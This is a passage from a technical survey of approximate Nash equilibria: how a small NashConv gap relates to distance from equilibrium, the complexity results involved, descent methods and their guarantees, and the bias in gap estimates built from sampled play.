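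The symbol κ has opposite meanings in two papers. Gilpin and colleagues write κ for 1/c, so a large κ means that a small gap guarantees little about the distance to equilibrium. Anagnostides and Sandholm (2024), in *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games*, write κ for c itself, so a larger κ gives a stronger guarantee.

The constant can be very small. The 0.99 example becomes a zero-sum game if an opponent with only one action pays the player, and c is then 0.01/√2, about 0.007. The constant can also be small when no action is inferior. Anagnostides and Sandholm give an example in which the equilibrium uses every action. Two players each name a number from 1 to 3. If the numbers match, the first player pays the second γ for a 1, 2γ for a 2, and 1 for a 3. Otherwise nobody pays. With γ = 0.01, both players' equilibrium probabilities are about 0.662, 0.331 and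 0.007.

Suppose instead that the first player always names 1 and the second always names 3. The first player loses nothing and cannot do better. The second could gain at most 0.01, by switching to 1, so the gap is 0.01. Yet the second player always names 3, which has probability 0.007 at equilibrium. Making γ smaller shrinks the gap but leaves the distance from equilibrium close to 1.

Bounding the distance to equilibrium from a measured gap requires a value for c. Mordukhovich, Peña and Roshchina (2010) derived an exact formula for it in *Applying Metric Regularity to Compute a Condition Measure of a Smoothing Algorithm*. At each profile that is not an equilibrium, the gap falls at some rate in the direction of steepest descent, and c is in effect the smallest of these rates. They warn that the formula is not easy to evaluate, and that computing such constants can be as hard as solving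 the original problem. Someone who has measured a small gap therefore knows that the distance is at most the gap divided by c, but usually doesn't know c.

Anagnostides and Sandholm show that tiny constants usually disappear when the payoffs are randomly perturbed. They add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every payoff. With high probability, the distance to equilibrium is then at most the gap times a polynomial in the numbers of actions and 1/σ. This is reassuring if the payoffs are rough measurements anyway, but the bound applies to the equilibrium of the noisy game, which can be far from the original one. In the 0.99 example, noise with σ = 0.1 makes the inferior action the better one about 47% of the time, and the new equilibrium is then at distance 1 from the old one.

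### Two players with other payoffs

Proportionality can fail once the game is not zero-sum. Consider this game:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

In a game where two players each choose A or B, let A's payoff exceed B's by the probability that the other player chooses B. A profile is an equilibrium whenever at least one player always chooses A. If both choose B with probability t, each can gain t² by switching to A, so NashConv is 2t², while the nearest equilibrium is at distance t. At t = 0.01, NashConv is 0.0002. Guaranteeing that an equilibrium is within 0.001 requires a NashConv below 0.000002, a threshold with roughly twice as many decimal places as the distance.

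*On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) proves that for every two-player game and every δ > 0, there is an ε > 0 such that every ε-Nash equilibrium is within δ of an exact one. This ε can be chosen so that its number of digits is at most a polynomial in the size of the game and the number of digits in δ, but it can still be exponentially small.

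The proof relies on the equilibrium conditions being linear once one fixes which actions each player uses. Starting from an ε-Nash equilibrium, Etessami and Yannakakis set up a linear program that searches nearby for a profile that violates these conditions as little as possible. The starting profile violates them by at most √ε, so the program's optimal value is also at most √ε. Because the program has rational coefficients, this value is a fraction with a limited number of digits, so it cannot be positive and extremely small. If √ε is below the smallest possible positive value, the optimal value is zero, and the program's solution is an exact equilibrium near the starting profile.

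### Three or more players

With more players, the required ε can have exponentially many digits. Etessami and Yannakakis build games in which the equilibrium probabilities are proportional to the results of an arithmetic calculation. The calculation begins with 1/2 and squares it m times, which gives

t = 2^(−2^m).

In the unique equilibrium, player 1 chooses two particular actions with probabilities t/K and 2t/K, for some K > 1. Player 4 guesses which of the two player 1 will choose, and earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. Guessing the more likely action earns 2t/K on average and guessing the other earns t/K, so player 4 always guesses the more likely one at the equilibrium.

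Suppose player 4 instead always guesses the other action. Player 4 could gain t/K by switching, and nobody else could gain anything, because player 4's guess does not affect their payoffs. The largest gain is less than t, but player 4's strategy is at distance 1 from equilibrium. Six squarings make t about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, far below the rounding error of around 10⁻¹⁶ at which solvers stop, according to Shoham and Leyton-Brown. The size of the game grows only polynomially with m, while writing t in binary takes about 2^m digits.

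The near-tie in the 0.99 example is written directly into the payoff table, whereas here it comes from multiplying probabilities. With three or more players, a player's payoff can depend on the product of two other players' probabilities, and repeated multiplication quickly produces tiny numbers. Etessami and Yannakakis obtain a distance of exactly 1 with four players and just under 1 with three. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) slightly overstates the theorem by giving the distance as 1 for a three-player game.

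These games are worst cases and do not indicate how often a small gap is misleading in ordinary games. But they show that computing an ε-Nash equilibrium and computing a profile within ε of an exact equilibrium are different problems. The ε-Nash problem is PPAD-complete. For three or more players, Etessami and Yannakakis prove that finding a profile near an exact equilibrium is complete for FIXP, a class they define. FIXP contains the problems that amount to finding a fixed point of a function built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. If the function can use multiplication only by constants and cannot use division by variables, the class shrinks to PPAD. *The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium* (2014) uses the name FIXPₐ for the version of FIXP that asks for approximate solutions.

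One sign of the extra difficulty is a link to the square-root sum problem, which asks whether √d₁ + … + √dₙ is at most k for given whole numbers d₁, …, dₙ and k. The sum can be so close to k that it is unclear how many digits one must compute. As of 2010, researchers had been trying since the 1970s to determine whether this problem is in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. Etessami and Yannakakis show that a method for approximating a single equilibrium probability to within any constant below 1/2 could be used to solve the square-root sum problem, even if it worked only for games with a unique equilibrium. The best general upper bound they knew for approximating an equilibrium was PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

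In a two-player game, knowing which actions the equilibrium uses reduces the problem to a linear program. With three players, approximating the equilibrium remains as hard as the square-root sum problem, even if one knows that the equilibrium is unique and gives every action positive probability.

### Limiting the loss of every action

Daskalakis and colleagues use a stricter notion, the well-supported ε-equilibrium, in which every action played with positive probability must have a payoff within ε of the best action's. *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games* (2014) follows their naming and calls the ordinary notion an "ε-approximate" equilibrium. Etessami and Yannakakis compare each action's payoff with the player's current payoff instead of the best action's, which can change ε by at most a factor of two.

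A well-supported ε-equilibrium is always an ordinary ε-Nash equilibrium, because a player's average shortfall cannot exceed the largest. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an ordinary ε-Nash equilibrium can be converted into a well-supported one, but the error bound grows from ε to the order of √ε.

1. For each player, find the actions that fall more than √ε short of the best. Their total probability is below √ε, since otherwise the average shortfall would exceed ε.
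2. Move all of that probability to the player's best action. Each strategy changes by less than √ε in total variation distance.
3. The other players' changes move the payoff of any action by at most (n − 1)√ε. The difference between two actions' payoffs therefore changes by at most 2(n − 1)√ε.

Every action still in use was within √ε of the best before the changes, so it is now within (2n − 1)√ε. Using a cutoff of √(2(n − 1)ε) in step 1 reduces this bound to 2√(2(n − 1)ε), which is √(8ε) for two players. In a two-player game, this method guarantees a well-supported 0.01-equilibrium only if the maximum gain is at most 0.0000125.

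For the drivers at 0.75, the conversion does much better than its guarantee. Each driver has a gain of 0.125, whose square root is about 0.354. The expected payoff of going right is 0.5 below that of keeping left, which is more than the square root, so the conversion moves all the probability of going right to keeping left. The result is the exact equilibrium in which both keep left.

The stricter condition does not bring the strategies closer to equilibrium. Suppose a player has three actions that always pay 1, 0.99 and 0.

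| Player's strategy | Gain | Largest shortfall of an action used | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the action that pays 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Choose the action that pays 0 with probability 0.01, otherwise the best | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

Of the strategies at distances 1 and 0.01, only the one at distance 1 meets the stricter condition with ε = 0.01. The condition excludes rare mistakes that greatly reduce the player's payoff.

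A well-supported ε-equilibrium may also be an exact equilibrium of the true game if the analyst knows the payoffs only to within ε. If each action in use is given a bonus equal to its shortfall, all the actions a player uses tie for best, and the profile is an exact equilibrium of the altered game. No bonus exceeds ε, so the altered game is consistent with what the analyst knows. The ordinary definition requires only the average bonus to be small, so the bonus for a rarely used action can be large.

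### Payoffs or predictions

Whether the strategies' distance from equilibrium matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a strong strategy for a two-player zero-sum game can ignore it, because the duality gap bounds how far each strategy's guaranteed payoff falls short of the value of the game. The players' actual payoffs also differ from their equilibrium payoffs by at most the gap.

If players ignore small gains, a profile with a small enough gap is stable whether or not an exact equilibrium is nearby. *The Search-and-Mix Paradigm in Approximate Nash Equilibrium Algorithms* (2023) accordingly treats ε-Nash equilibrium as a description of players with limited rationality, as well as a target for computation.

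Outside zero-sum games, however, a player's choice of action can barely change their own payoff but greatly change another player's. Suppose the player in the 0.99 example has a neighbour with only one action, who receives 1 if the player chooses the better action and 0 otherwise. If the player chooses the worse action, NashConv is still 0.01, because the neighbour cannot deviate. But the neighbour gets 0 instead of the equilibrium payoff of 1, so a small gap in these games does not guarantee that either the strategies or the payoffs are close to equilibrium.

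The distance matters most for prediction. Awasthi and colleagues point out that if some ε-equilibria are far from the exact ones, predicting how people will play may be impossible even in principle. Etessami and Yannakakis also treat equilibria as predictions, so they want to approximate exact equilibria directly. This helps only if the players optimise exactly. In the example, a player who ignores differences of 0.01 may choose either action, and an observer who knows the exact equilibrium still cannot predict which.

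Awasthi and colleagues therefore study games in which every ε-equilibrium lies within a small distance Δ of a single exact equilibrium, so that prediction works for both kinds of player. Several familiar games have this property. In matching pennies with payoffs of 0 and 1, if neither player can gain more than 0.01 by deviating, both are within about 0.0102 of the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie, they are within 0.04 under the same condition. If the equilibrium of a two-player game leaves some action unused, Δ cannot be smaller than ε, because a player can move ε of probability to that action without letting either player gain more than ε by deviating.

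## Minimising the gap when the payoffs are known

The gap is a natural loss function for a search because one can compute it without knowing an equilibrium and its minimum is always zero. A search that gets stuck at a positive value has therefore not found an equilibrium. In most optimisation problems the minimum is not known in advance, so when a search stops improving, it is unclear whether a better solution exists. The final value of the gap is also an upper bound on how much any player could gain by deviating, however the search found the profile.

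### Differentiating with the best responses held fixed

NashConv contains a maximum for every player, which makes it awkward to differentiate. The usual device is to compute a pure best response bⱼ for each player j, hold these responses fixed, and differentiate what remains:

Σⱼ [uⱼ(bⱼ, x₋ⱼ) − uⱼ(x)].

If every player has a single best action, a small change in x leaves those actions best, so this expression equals NashConv near x and has the same derivative. NashConv has kinks where best actions tie. At a kink, each choice of best response gives the slope of one of the smooth pieces that meet there, and descent methods can use any of these slopes as a subgradient.

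Write uⱼ(a, bⱼ) for what player j earns if player i always plays action a, player j plays bⱼ and everyone else follows x. The derivative with respect to player i's probability of action a is

gᵢ(a) = Σ [uⱼ(a, bⱼ) − uⱼ(a, x₋ᵢ)] − uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the players other than i. The last term is what the action earns for player i. Each bracket is what player j would gain by switching to bⱼ if player i always played a. Descent moves against the derivative, so it favours actions that pay player i well and leave the others with little reason to switch to their current best responses. A player who simply maximised its own payoff would ignore the brackets.

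Suppose each driver keeps left with probability 0.9. Each driver's best response is to keep left, and the formula gives −0.8 for left and −0.2 for right. With a step size of 0.1, the probabilities change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.98, 0.12), which sum to 1.1. Projecting back onto the simplex gives (0.93, 0.07). If both drivers take this step, NashConv falls from 0.16 to about 0.12.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating N-Player Nash Equilibrium through Gradient Descent*, avoid the projection by giving each action an unrestricted number θᵢ(a) and setting

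xᵢ(a) = exp(θᵢ(a)) / Σ exp(θᵢ(b)),

where the sum runs over player i's actions. This is the softmax function, and its output is always a probability distribution. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to θᵢ(a) is

xᵢ(a) · [gᵢ(a) − Σ xᵢ(b) gᵢ(b)].

Because of the factor xᵢ(a), the parameter of a rarely used action hardly changes, even if the action is much better than the ones in use. Softmax also gives every action a positive probability, so descent can approach a pure equilibrium but never reach it. For the drivers, NashConv near "both keep left" falls roughly in proportion to 1/S, where S is the sum of the step sizes so far. Wang and colleagues start with a step size of 0.5 and multiply it by 0.8 every 100 iterations, so S can never exceed 250. With that schedule, each driver could still gain about 0.002 by deviating, however long the program ran.

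### The landscape of the drivers' game

With two drivers and two actions each, we can tabulate the whole loss, NashConv. The rows below give the first driver's probability of keeping left, and the columns give the second's.

| | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| **0.25** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| **0.5** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
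| **0.75** | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **1** | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The three zeros are the three equilibria. If p and q are the drivers' probabilities and both are at least 0.5,

NashConv = 0.25 − 4(p − 0.75)(q − 0.75).

At p = q = 0.75, NashConv is 0.25 but both its derivatives are zero. This point is a saddle: moving both probabilities up or both down lowers NashConv, moving them in opposite directions raises it, and moving only one leaves it unchanged. Gradient descent that starts exactly there never moves, though each driver could gain 0.125 by always keeping left. By symmetry, p = q = 0.25 is also a saddle.

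A random starting point is unlikely to be a saddle, but the saddles also affect where descent goes from other points. With small projected steps, descent on NashConv reaches "both keep left" only if p + q starts above 1.5, and "both keep right" only if p + q starts below 0.5. These regions are triangles, each covering an eighth of the square of starting points. Because NashConv does not reward high payoffs, descent from nearly all of the remaining three-quarters leads to the worst equilibrium, the coin toss, where each driver earns 0.5 instead of 1.

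NashConv also has a kink at the coin toss, which makes the last stage of the search difficult. If the drivers' probabilities are 0.5 + s and 0.5 + t for small positive s and t, NashConv is about s + t. Its slope stays near 1 all the way to the equilibrium, so steps of fixed size jump back and forth across it. The step size has to shrink for the search to settle at a mixed equilibrium, but not so fast that the search stalls before it gets there.

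### Tests on games with several players

Wang and colleagues prove that their method converges at a rate of 1/T if every payoff is a convex function of the whole profile, but expected payoffs in a normal-form game generally do not meet this condition. The proof also assumes that the gradient of NashConv is continuous, when in fact the gradient jumps wherever NashConv has a kink. The experimental results are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

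In those experiments, payoffs lay between 0 and 1, every algorithm ran for 1,000 iterations, and the score was the maximum gain averaged over 100 games of each type. On random games with ten actions per player and two to six players, descent had the lowest score at every size. Fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the others' average past play, did fairly well on most of the games. Regret matching did badly, as expected, because in general it approaches only coarse correlated equilibria.

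The scores sometimes improved as the random games grew, probably because of the games rather than the algorithm. With six players and ten actions each, an action's payoff against uniformly random opponents is an average of 100,000 random numbers, so all actions earn almost exactly 0.5. If everyone chooses uniformly at random, the maximum gain is already about 0.002. A better test used GAMUT, a collection of structured games from the literature. Descent had the best score on nine types of game with three to five players, including congestion games and a many-player prisoner's dilemma, but no algorithm was best on every type.

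### The sum against the maximum as an objective

The maximum gain is usually the quantity one wants to be small, but it is difficult to minimise directly. Its subgradient depends on only one player's gain, and reducing that gain can increase another player's.

Suppose both drivers keep left with probability 0.8, so each has a gain of 0.12. Because the gains are tied, a descent step on the maximum follows the gradient of only one driver's gain. A step of size 0.05 on the first driver's gain changes the probabilities to 0.83 and 0.78. The first driver's gain falls to about 0.095, but the second's rises to about 0.145, so the maximum rises. The next step then reduces the second driver's gain and raises the first's. A step of the same size to reduce the sum of the gains changes both probabilities to 0.81, which lowers both gains to about 0.118.

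Ganzfried compared minimising the sum of the players' gains with minimising the maximum gain on three-player Kuhn poker with five cards. Exact solvers can handle the usual four-card version, but the best one Ganzfried cites could not solve the five-card version in eight hours. The method, projected exploitability descent, represents a strategy by the probabilities of a player's sequences of actions. Payoffs are still linear in each player's own strategy, so best responses come from linear programs and the subgradient has the same form as in a normal-form game. After 20,000 iterations, minimising the sum had reduced the maximum gain to 0.0016, while minimising the maximum directly had reduced it only to 0.0236, about 15 times as much.

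Ganzfried also ran fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which applies regret matching at each decision point of a sequential game, and scored both by their average strategies. On the five-card game, CFR did extremely well for several hundred iterations and then got considerably worse. Fictitious play improved quickly but kept oscillating. Its maximum gain was similar to that of descent, but descent had a much smaller sum of gains. Descent was slower at first but improved almost without interruption, partly because its step size shrank by a factor of about 160 over the run.

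On the six-card game, both fictitious play and CFR beat descent throughout. Ganzfried therefore ran fictitious play for 1,000 iterations and started descent from the best profile found. This hybrid brought both the maximum and the sum well below 0.0001 and did better than a hybrid that began with CFR. These results come from one family of poker games, with every method starting from uniform strategies, so the ranking could differ elsewhere. But it makes sense to begin with a method that makes quick progress and finish with one that reduces the gap directly, because how well descent does depends on where it starts.

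### Descent on the maximum gain with a guarantee

None of these methods has a worst-case guarantee. *An Optimization Approach for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Tsaknakis and Spirakis, 2008) obtained one for two-player games by descending on the maximum gain, taking both players into account at every step.

Let R(x, y) and C(x, y) be the row and column players' expected payoffs, with all payoffs between 0 and 1. Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis (2022), in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*, set out the procedure as follows.

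1. Make the two gains equal. If the row player's gain is larger, hold y fixed and use a linear program to find the x that makes this gain as small as possible without letting it fall below the column player's. If the column player's gain is larger, do the same with the roles exchanged. The maximum gain never rises in this step.
2. Find the best direction. If the profile moves a small fraction of the way from (x, y) towards (x′, y′), the row player's gain changes at the rate

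   max R(i, y′) − R(x, y′) − R(x′, y) + R(x, y) − f,

   where i runs over the row player's current best actions and f is the common gain. The column player's rate has the same form. Another linear program chooses x′ and y′ to make the larger of the two rates as low as possible.
3. If even the best direction lowers the maximum gain at a rate of no more than δ, stop. Otherwise, move a fraction δ/(δ + 2) of the way towards (x′, y′) and return to step 1.

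The procedure stops at an approximately stationary profile, where no small move reduces the maximum gain by much to first order. Tsaknakis and Spirakis show that it does so in O(1/δ²) steps, and report a later improvement to O((1/δ) log(1/δ)). If the players' payoffs always sum to the same constant, every exactly stationary profile is an equilibrium.

In other games, a stationary profile can be poor. *On Tightness of Tsaknakis-Spirakis Descent Methods for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2021) gives this example:

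| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Bottom is always better for the row player and right is always better for the column player, so the only equilibrium is (bottom, right), where both earn 1. Yet (top, left) is stationary, even though each player has a gain of 0.5 there. If the row player moves towards bottom, its own gain falls but the column player's rises at the same rate. If both move at once, these effects cancel to first order. NashConv in this game is 1 − st, where s and t are the probabilities of bottom and right, so its gradient is also zero at (top, left). Descent on the sum escapes from any starting point where s and t are both positive.

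A gain of 0.5 is no better than what a much simpler algorithm by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou guarantees. It takes any row strategy, finds the column player's best response to it, and then finds the row player's best response to that. The column player plays the response found for it, and the row player mixes the two row strategies equally. Half of the row player's mix is a best response to the column player's strategy, and the column player's strategy is a best response to the other half, so neither player can gain more than 0.5 by deviating.

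Tsaknakis and Spirakis do better by using the dual of the linear program in step 2. Its solution supplies a best response w to the column player's stationary strategy y*, a best response z to the row player's stationary strategy x*, and a weight ρ between 0 and 1. Define

λ = R(w, z) − R(x*, z), μ = C(w, z) − C(w, y*).

Thus λ is the row player's advantage from using w instead of x* when the column player uses z, and μ is the corresponding advantage for the column player. At an exactly stationary profile, the absence of a downhill direction implies that f is at most ρλ and at most (1 − ρ)μ. Together, these bounds give

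f ≤ λμ/(λ + μ).

The stationary profile is therefore good if either advantage is small. If both are large, the profile (w, z) is good. The row player earns at least λ there and cannot earn more than 1, so it can gain at most 1 − λ by deviating. Likewise, the column player can gain at most 1 − μ. In the example above, both advantages are 1 and (w, z) is the exact equilibrium.

Taking the better of these two profiles guarantees that neither player can gain more than about 0.382. A mixture lowers this bound. When λ is at least μ, the column player plays z, and the row player plays w with probability 1/(1 + λ − μ) and x* otherwise. Neither player's gain then exceeds (1 − μ)/(1 + λ − μ). In the worst case, where μ is about 0.583 and λ is about 0.813, this bound and the bound for the stationary profile are both 0.3393. The procedure reaches only an approximately stationary profile, so the full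 guarantee is 0.3393 plus an arbitrarily small δ.

### How tight the guarantee is

Better analysis cannot lower that figure. *On Tightness of Tsaknakis-Spirakis Descent Methods for Approximate Nash Equilibria* constructs a game with three actions per player in which a stationary profile leaves a maximum gain of 0.3393. No mixture of x* with w and y* with z gives a smaller one, because neither the stationary strategies nor the dual ones use the actions in the game's pure equilibrium, which pays both players 1.

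The same work also generated many such games. In most of the larger ones, a small perturbation of the profile let the algorithm reach a distant and much better one, though this failed in some games. Fictitious play and regret matching found profiles in these games with gaps far below the guaranteed 0.3393. Earlier experiments had hardly ever come near the worst case.

Later researchers improved the guarantee by keeping the descent and changing what follows it. Deligkas and colleagues added best responses to equal mixtures of the stationary and dual strategies, which lowered the bound to 1/3 + δ. This bound is also tight. Li and Li's algorithm, which reaches about 0.3095, is deterministic and uses the same descent, although Tsaknakis and Spirakis had suggested that going below 1/3 would probably require a radically different approach, perhaps a randomised one. After the descent, the algorithm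 solves four linear programs, each of which fixes one player's strategy and chooses the other's to minimise the maximum gain. It also searches for the best pair of mixtures of stationary and dual strategies, and returns the best of five resulting profiles. Li and Li used OpenAI's Codex, an AI coding agent, to propose and refine the construction and to develop the proof. In symmetric games, where exchanging the players' roles changes nothing, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026) also gets below 1/3, with both players using the same strategy.

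### What descent can promise

The complexity results described earlier limit such improvements. Each step of the Tsaknakis-Spirakis descent takes polynomial time, and the number of steps grows only polynomially with 1/δ. If every stationary profile were an equilibrium, the method would solve PPAD-complete problems in polynomial time. Unless all PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time, any descent with polynomial-time steps must therefore stop short of equilibrium on some games or take more than polynomially many steps.

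Accepting an approximate equilibrium makes the problem easier only to a point. Deligkas and colleagues recount that Chen, Deng and Teng showed no algorithm can find an ε-Nash equilibrium in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε, unless PPAD equals P. For any fixed ε, an older method that searches over strategies with few actions finds an ε-Nash equilibrium in time n^(O(log n / ε²)), where n is the number of actions per player. This is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential. Under a stronger hardness assumption, Rubinstein showed that no algorithm can do much better when ε is small enough. Nobody has determined which values of ε between that unspecified small constant and about 0.3095 can be guaranteed in polynomial time.

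A descent method is therefore guaranteed to find a stationary profile, and in two-player games a profile whose maximum gain is below a fixed fraction of the payoff range. It isn't guaranteed to bring the gap near zero on every game, but the user can compute the gap at the profile it finds. They can accept a maximum gain of 0.0001 on a particular game without a worst-case theorem, or try another starting point if the gain is 0.2.

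### Squared gains

Squaring is one way to remove the kinks. McKelvey's *A Liapunov Function for Nash Equilibria* is the source of the best-known loss of this kind, which sums the squared surpluses of all the players' actions:

L(x) = Σ max(0, uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x))²,

where the sum runs over every player i and every action a. The surpluses are the same ones that appear in Nash's 1951 proof. L is zero exactly at the equilibria, and its derivative is continuous, because the square of a quantity flattens out as the quantity reaches zero.

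Each player's deviation gain is its largest surplus, so the maximum gain is at most √L. The gain can therefore be much larger than the loss when the loss is tiny, as with the regularised value V_α. For the drivers at 0.75, each driver has one surplus of 0.125, so L is 0.03125. Squaring makes the loss smoother, but the gradient of L is still zero there and the point is still a saddle.

Gambit includes a solver based on this function. According to The Gambit Project's *Gambit Documentation* (2026), it generates random starting points and minimises L by conjugate gradient descent, which combines the current gradient with the previous direction. It may fail to find any equilibrium. The Gambit Project's tutorial *Agent and standard notions of extensive form games* explains that the solver can end at a local minimum where L is positive. According to The Gambit Project's *gambit-liap*, the solver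 decides whether to accept a result based on the maximum gain as a fraction of the game's payoff range. Ganzfried's method also minimises a smooth loss and then checks the maximum gain.

### Learning the best responses

Best responses can be too costly to compute afresh at every step, for example when actions are continuous or strategies are neural networks. Since NashConv is the maximum of the Nikaido-Isoda function ψ(x, y) over y, one can instead treat the search as a contest over

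min over x of max over y of ψ(x, y),

and improve x and y together. Goktas and Greenwald developed methods of this type with polynomial-time guarantees for a class of games in which the minimisation is convex and the maximisation is concave. One of their methods updates x and y with an extra look-ahead step, and another takes several steps on y for each step on x.

Martin and Sandholm point out that outside such classes, updating both at once can cycle. In a game with payoff xy, where x and y are real numbers, the best response to x changes direction whenever x changes sign. A single stored response is therefore always out of date and has to be relearned after each change. They propose two remedies.

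Their first method trains a function b that takes the whole profile x as input and returns a response for every player. Training adjusts the parameters of x to lower ψ(x, b(x)) and those of b to raise it. Because b can return different responses to different profiles, it can keep what it learned earlier. In the experiments, b is a neural network. If the strategies are also networks, b takes their parameters as input.

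The other method keeps several candidate responses for each player and trains the profile against whichever is currently best. If only the best candidate were updated and the same one always led, the others would never be used. Martin and Sandholm therefore weight the updates by rank. With three candidates, the best gets a full update, the second gets two-thirds of one and the worst gets one-third. They report that both methods outperform earlier ones on a range of continuous games and on training generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real data.

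Learned responses weaken the guarantee, however. For any y, ψ(x, y) is at most NashConv, so a loss computed from imperfect responses can underestimate the sum of the gains but never overestimate it. The loss may reach zero because x is an equilibrium or because b does not produce a profitable deviation even though one exists. With a payoff table, one can tell which is the case by computing exact best responses once, at the end.

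### One network for many games

All these methods start again for each new game. A network can instead be trained to take a payoff table as input and output a strategy profile. Duan and colleagues trained such networks to approximate Nash equilibria, and Marris and colleagues have also trained them for correlated equilibria. In the Nash case, each training step can use a randomly drawn game to compute the gap of the network's profile and adjust the weights with the subgradient derived above, so training doesn't require games with known equilibria. The trained network produces a profile for a new game in a single pass, and the profile's exact gap can be computed from the payoff table.

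The gap is also easier for a network to keep small than the distance to a known equilibrium. Suppose one action has payoff 1 and another has payoff 1 + t. As t passes through zero, the equilibrium jumps from one action to the other, but a network's output varies continuously with its input, so it has to pass through mixtures of the two. Close to t = 0, those mixtures are far from the equilibrium, but the player could gain at most |t| by deviating from them, so the gap stays small.

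In other cases continuity and symmetry restrict which equilibrium a network can return. Many networks are designed so that relabelling the actions in the payoff table relabels the output in the same way. Exchanging left and right for both drivers leaves their table unchanged, so such a network must give left and right equal probability and can return only the coin toss, the worst of the three equilibria. Training does not remove the computational obstacle either. A network of moderate size runs in polynomial time, so unless PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time, no efficiently constructed family of such networks can achieve a tiny gap on every game. A low average gap on the training distribution is evidence only about games like those in training, and for any other game one has to compute the gap again.

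## Estimating the gap from sampled play

Computing a gap exactly for n players with m actions each takes all n·mⁿ entries of the payoff table. Two players with ten actions each need 200 numbers, but ten such players need 100 billion, so large games require sampling. One draws an action for each player from the current profile, looks up or simulates the payoffs, and averages over many draws. The average is an unbiased estimator of a player's current payoff, meaning that its expected value is the true payoff. The payoff of a best response is harder to estimate because it is a maximum over the player's actions.

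### How a maximum inflates the estimate

Suppose both players in matching pennies toss fair coins, which is the exact equilibrium, and someone uses one sampled action of the column player to estimate the row player's gain from deviating. Whether the sample is heads or tails, the row player appears to earn 1 by matching it. The row player's own coin toss earns 0 on average against either action, so the estimated gain is always 1, although the true gain is 0.

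With 100 samples, heads and tails rarely split exactly 50–50, and the estimated best response exploits the imbalance. The estimated gain then averages about 0.08 per player, which makes the estimated NashConv about 0.16. This error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, so reducing it to 0.01 per player takes about 6,400 samples. The samples must also be pooled before taking the maximum, because the average of even a million one-sample estimates is still 1 per player.

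The same thing happens in every game, because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be one that noise has raised. With payoffs between 0 and 1, m actions and K pooled samples, the expected overestimate is at most √(ln m / (2K)), which is about 0.19 for 1,000 actions and 100 samples. The overestimate is usually largest when several actions tie for best, as they do at a mixed equilibrium. If one action is far better than the rest, it nearly always has the highest sampled payoff, so the estimate is almost unbiased.

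When searching for an equilibrium, the bias can matter more than the noise. In matching pennies, the expected one-sample estimate of NashConv is 2 at every profile, so it cannot guide a search. In the drivers' game, it is 2 minus the drivers' combined payoff, which is 0 at the two pure equilibria, 0.75 when both keep left with probability 0.75, and 1 at the coin toss. Descent on this estimate would move away from the coin toss, even though it is an exact equilibrium. Gemp and colleagues plot the same effect in a game of Chicken, where the mixed equilibrium disappears from the sampled version of NashConv.

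Splitting the samples avoids the pooled estimate's upward bias when the goal is only to check a finished profile. One batch is used to choose the action that looks best, and a fresh batch to estimate how much that action gains. The expected estimate can't exceed the true gain from the best deviation, since the chosen action is one possible deviation. It can be lower if the first batch leads to the wrong choice, so the split estimate is too low on average.

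Most of the smoother losses are also biased when estimated from sampled payoffs, because they apply nonlinear operations to the payoffs. McKelvey's function squares the positive part of each surplus, and the gradient-based Nikaido-Isoda loss projects a step onto the simplex. Some other losses let the search leave the simplex and penalise it for doing so, but then a player's numbers may not form a probability distribution from which to sample actions.

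### Centred payoffs and two independent samples

Gemp and colleagues designed a loss that can be estimated without bias. It uses the adjusted gradient from the gradient-based Nikaido-Isoda loss, which is player i's list of payoffs uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) minus the list's average. This centred payoff gradient, cᵢ(x), is zero exactly when all the player's actions tie. With equal weights on the players, the loss is

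ℓ(x) = Σ ‖cᵢ(x)‖²,

where ‖cᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. For the drivers at 0.75, the payoffs of left and right are 0.75 and 0.25, the centred vector is (0.25, −0.25), and ℓ is 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25.

Centring is linear, so the centred vector of a sampled payoff list is an unbiased estimate of cᵢ. Squaring this estimate would reintroduce bias, because the expected square of a noisy number exceeds the square of its expected value by the variance. Multiplying estimates from two independent samples avoids this bias. If Y and Y′ are independent, unbiased estimates of the same quantity, the expected value of YY′ is the product of their expected values, which is the square of that quantity.

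At the equilibrium of matching pennies, one sampled opponent action gives the row player the vector (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Its squared length is always 2, but the true value is 0. The dot product of the vectors from two independent samples is 2 when the samples agree and −2 when they differ. These cases are equally likely, so the average is 0. However, each individual estimate is off by 2, and half of them are negative even though the loss can't be.

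Gemp and colleagues describe several ways to obtain the payoff lists: compute them exactly, sample only the other players' actions and look up the payoff for each of one's own, or sample everyone's actions. In the last case, the player picks one of its m actions uniformly at random and multiplies the observed payoff by m to make up for the actions it did not try. For ten players with ten actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, each method requires the following.

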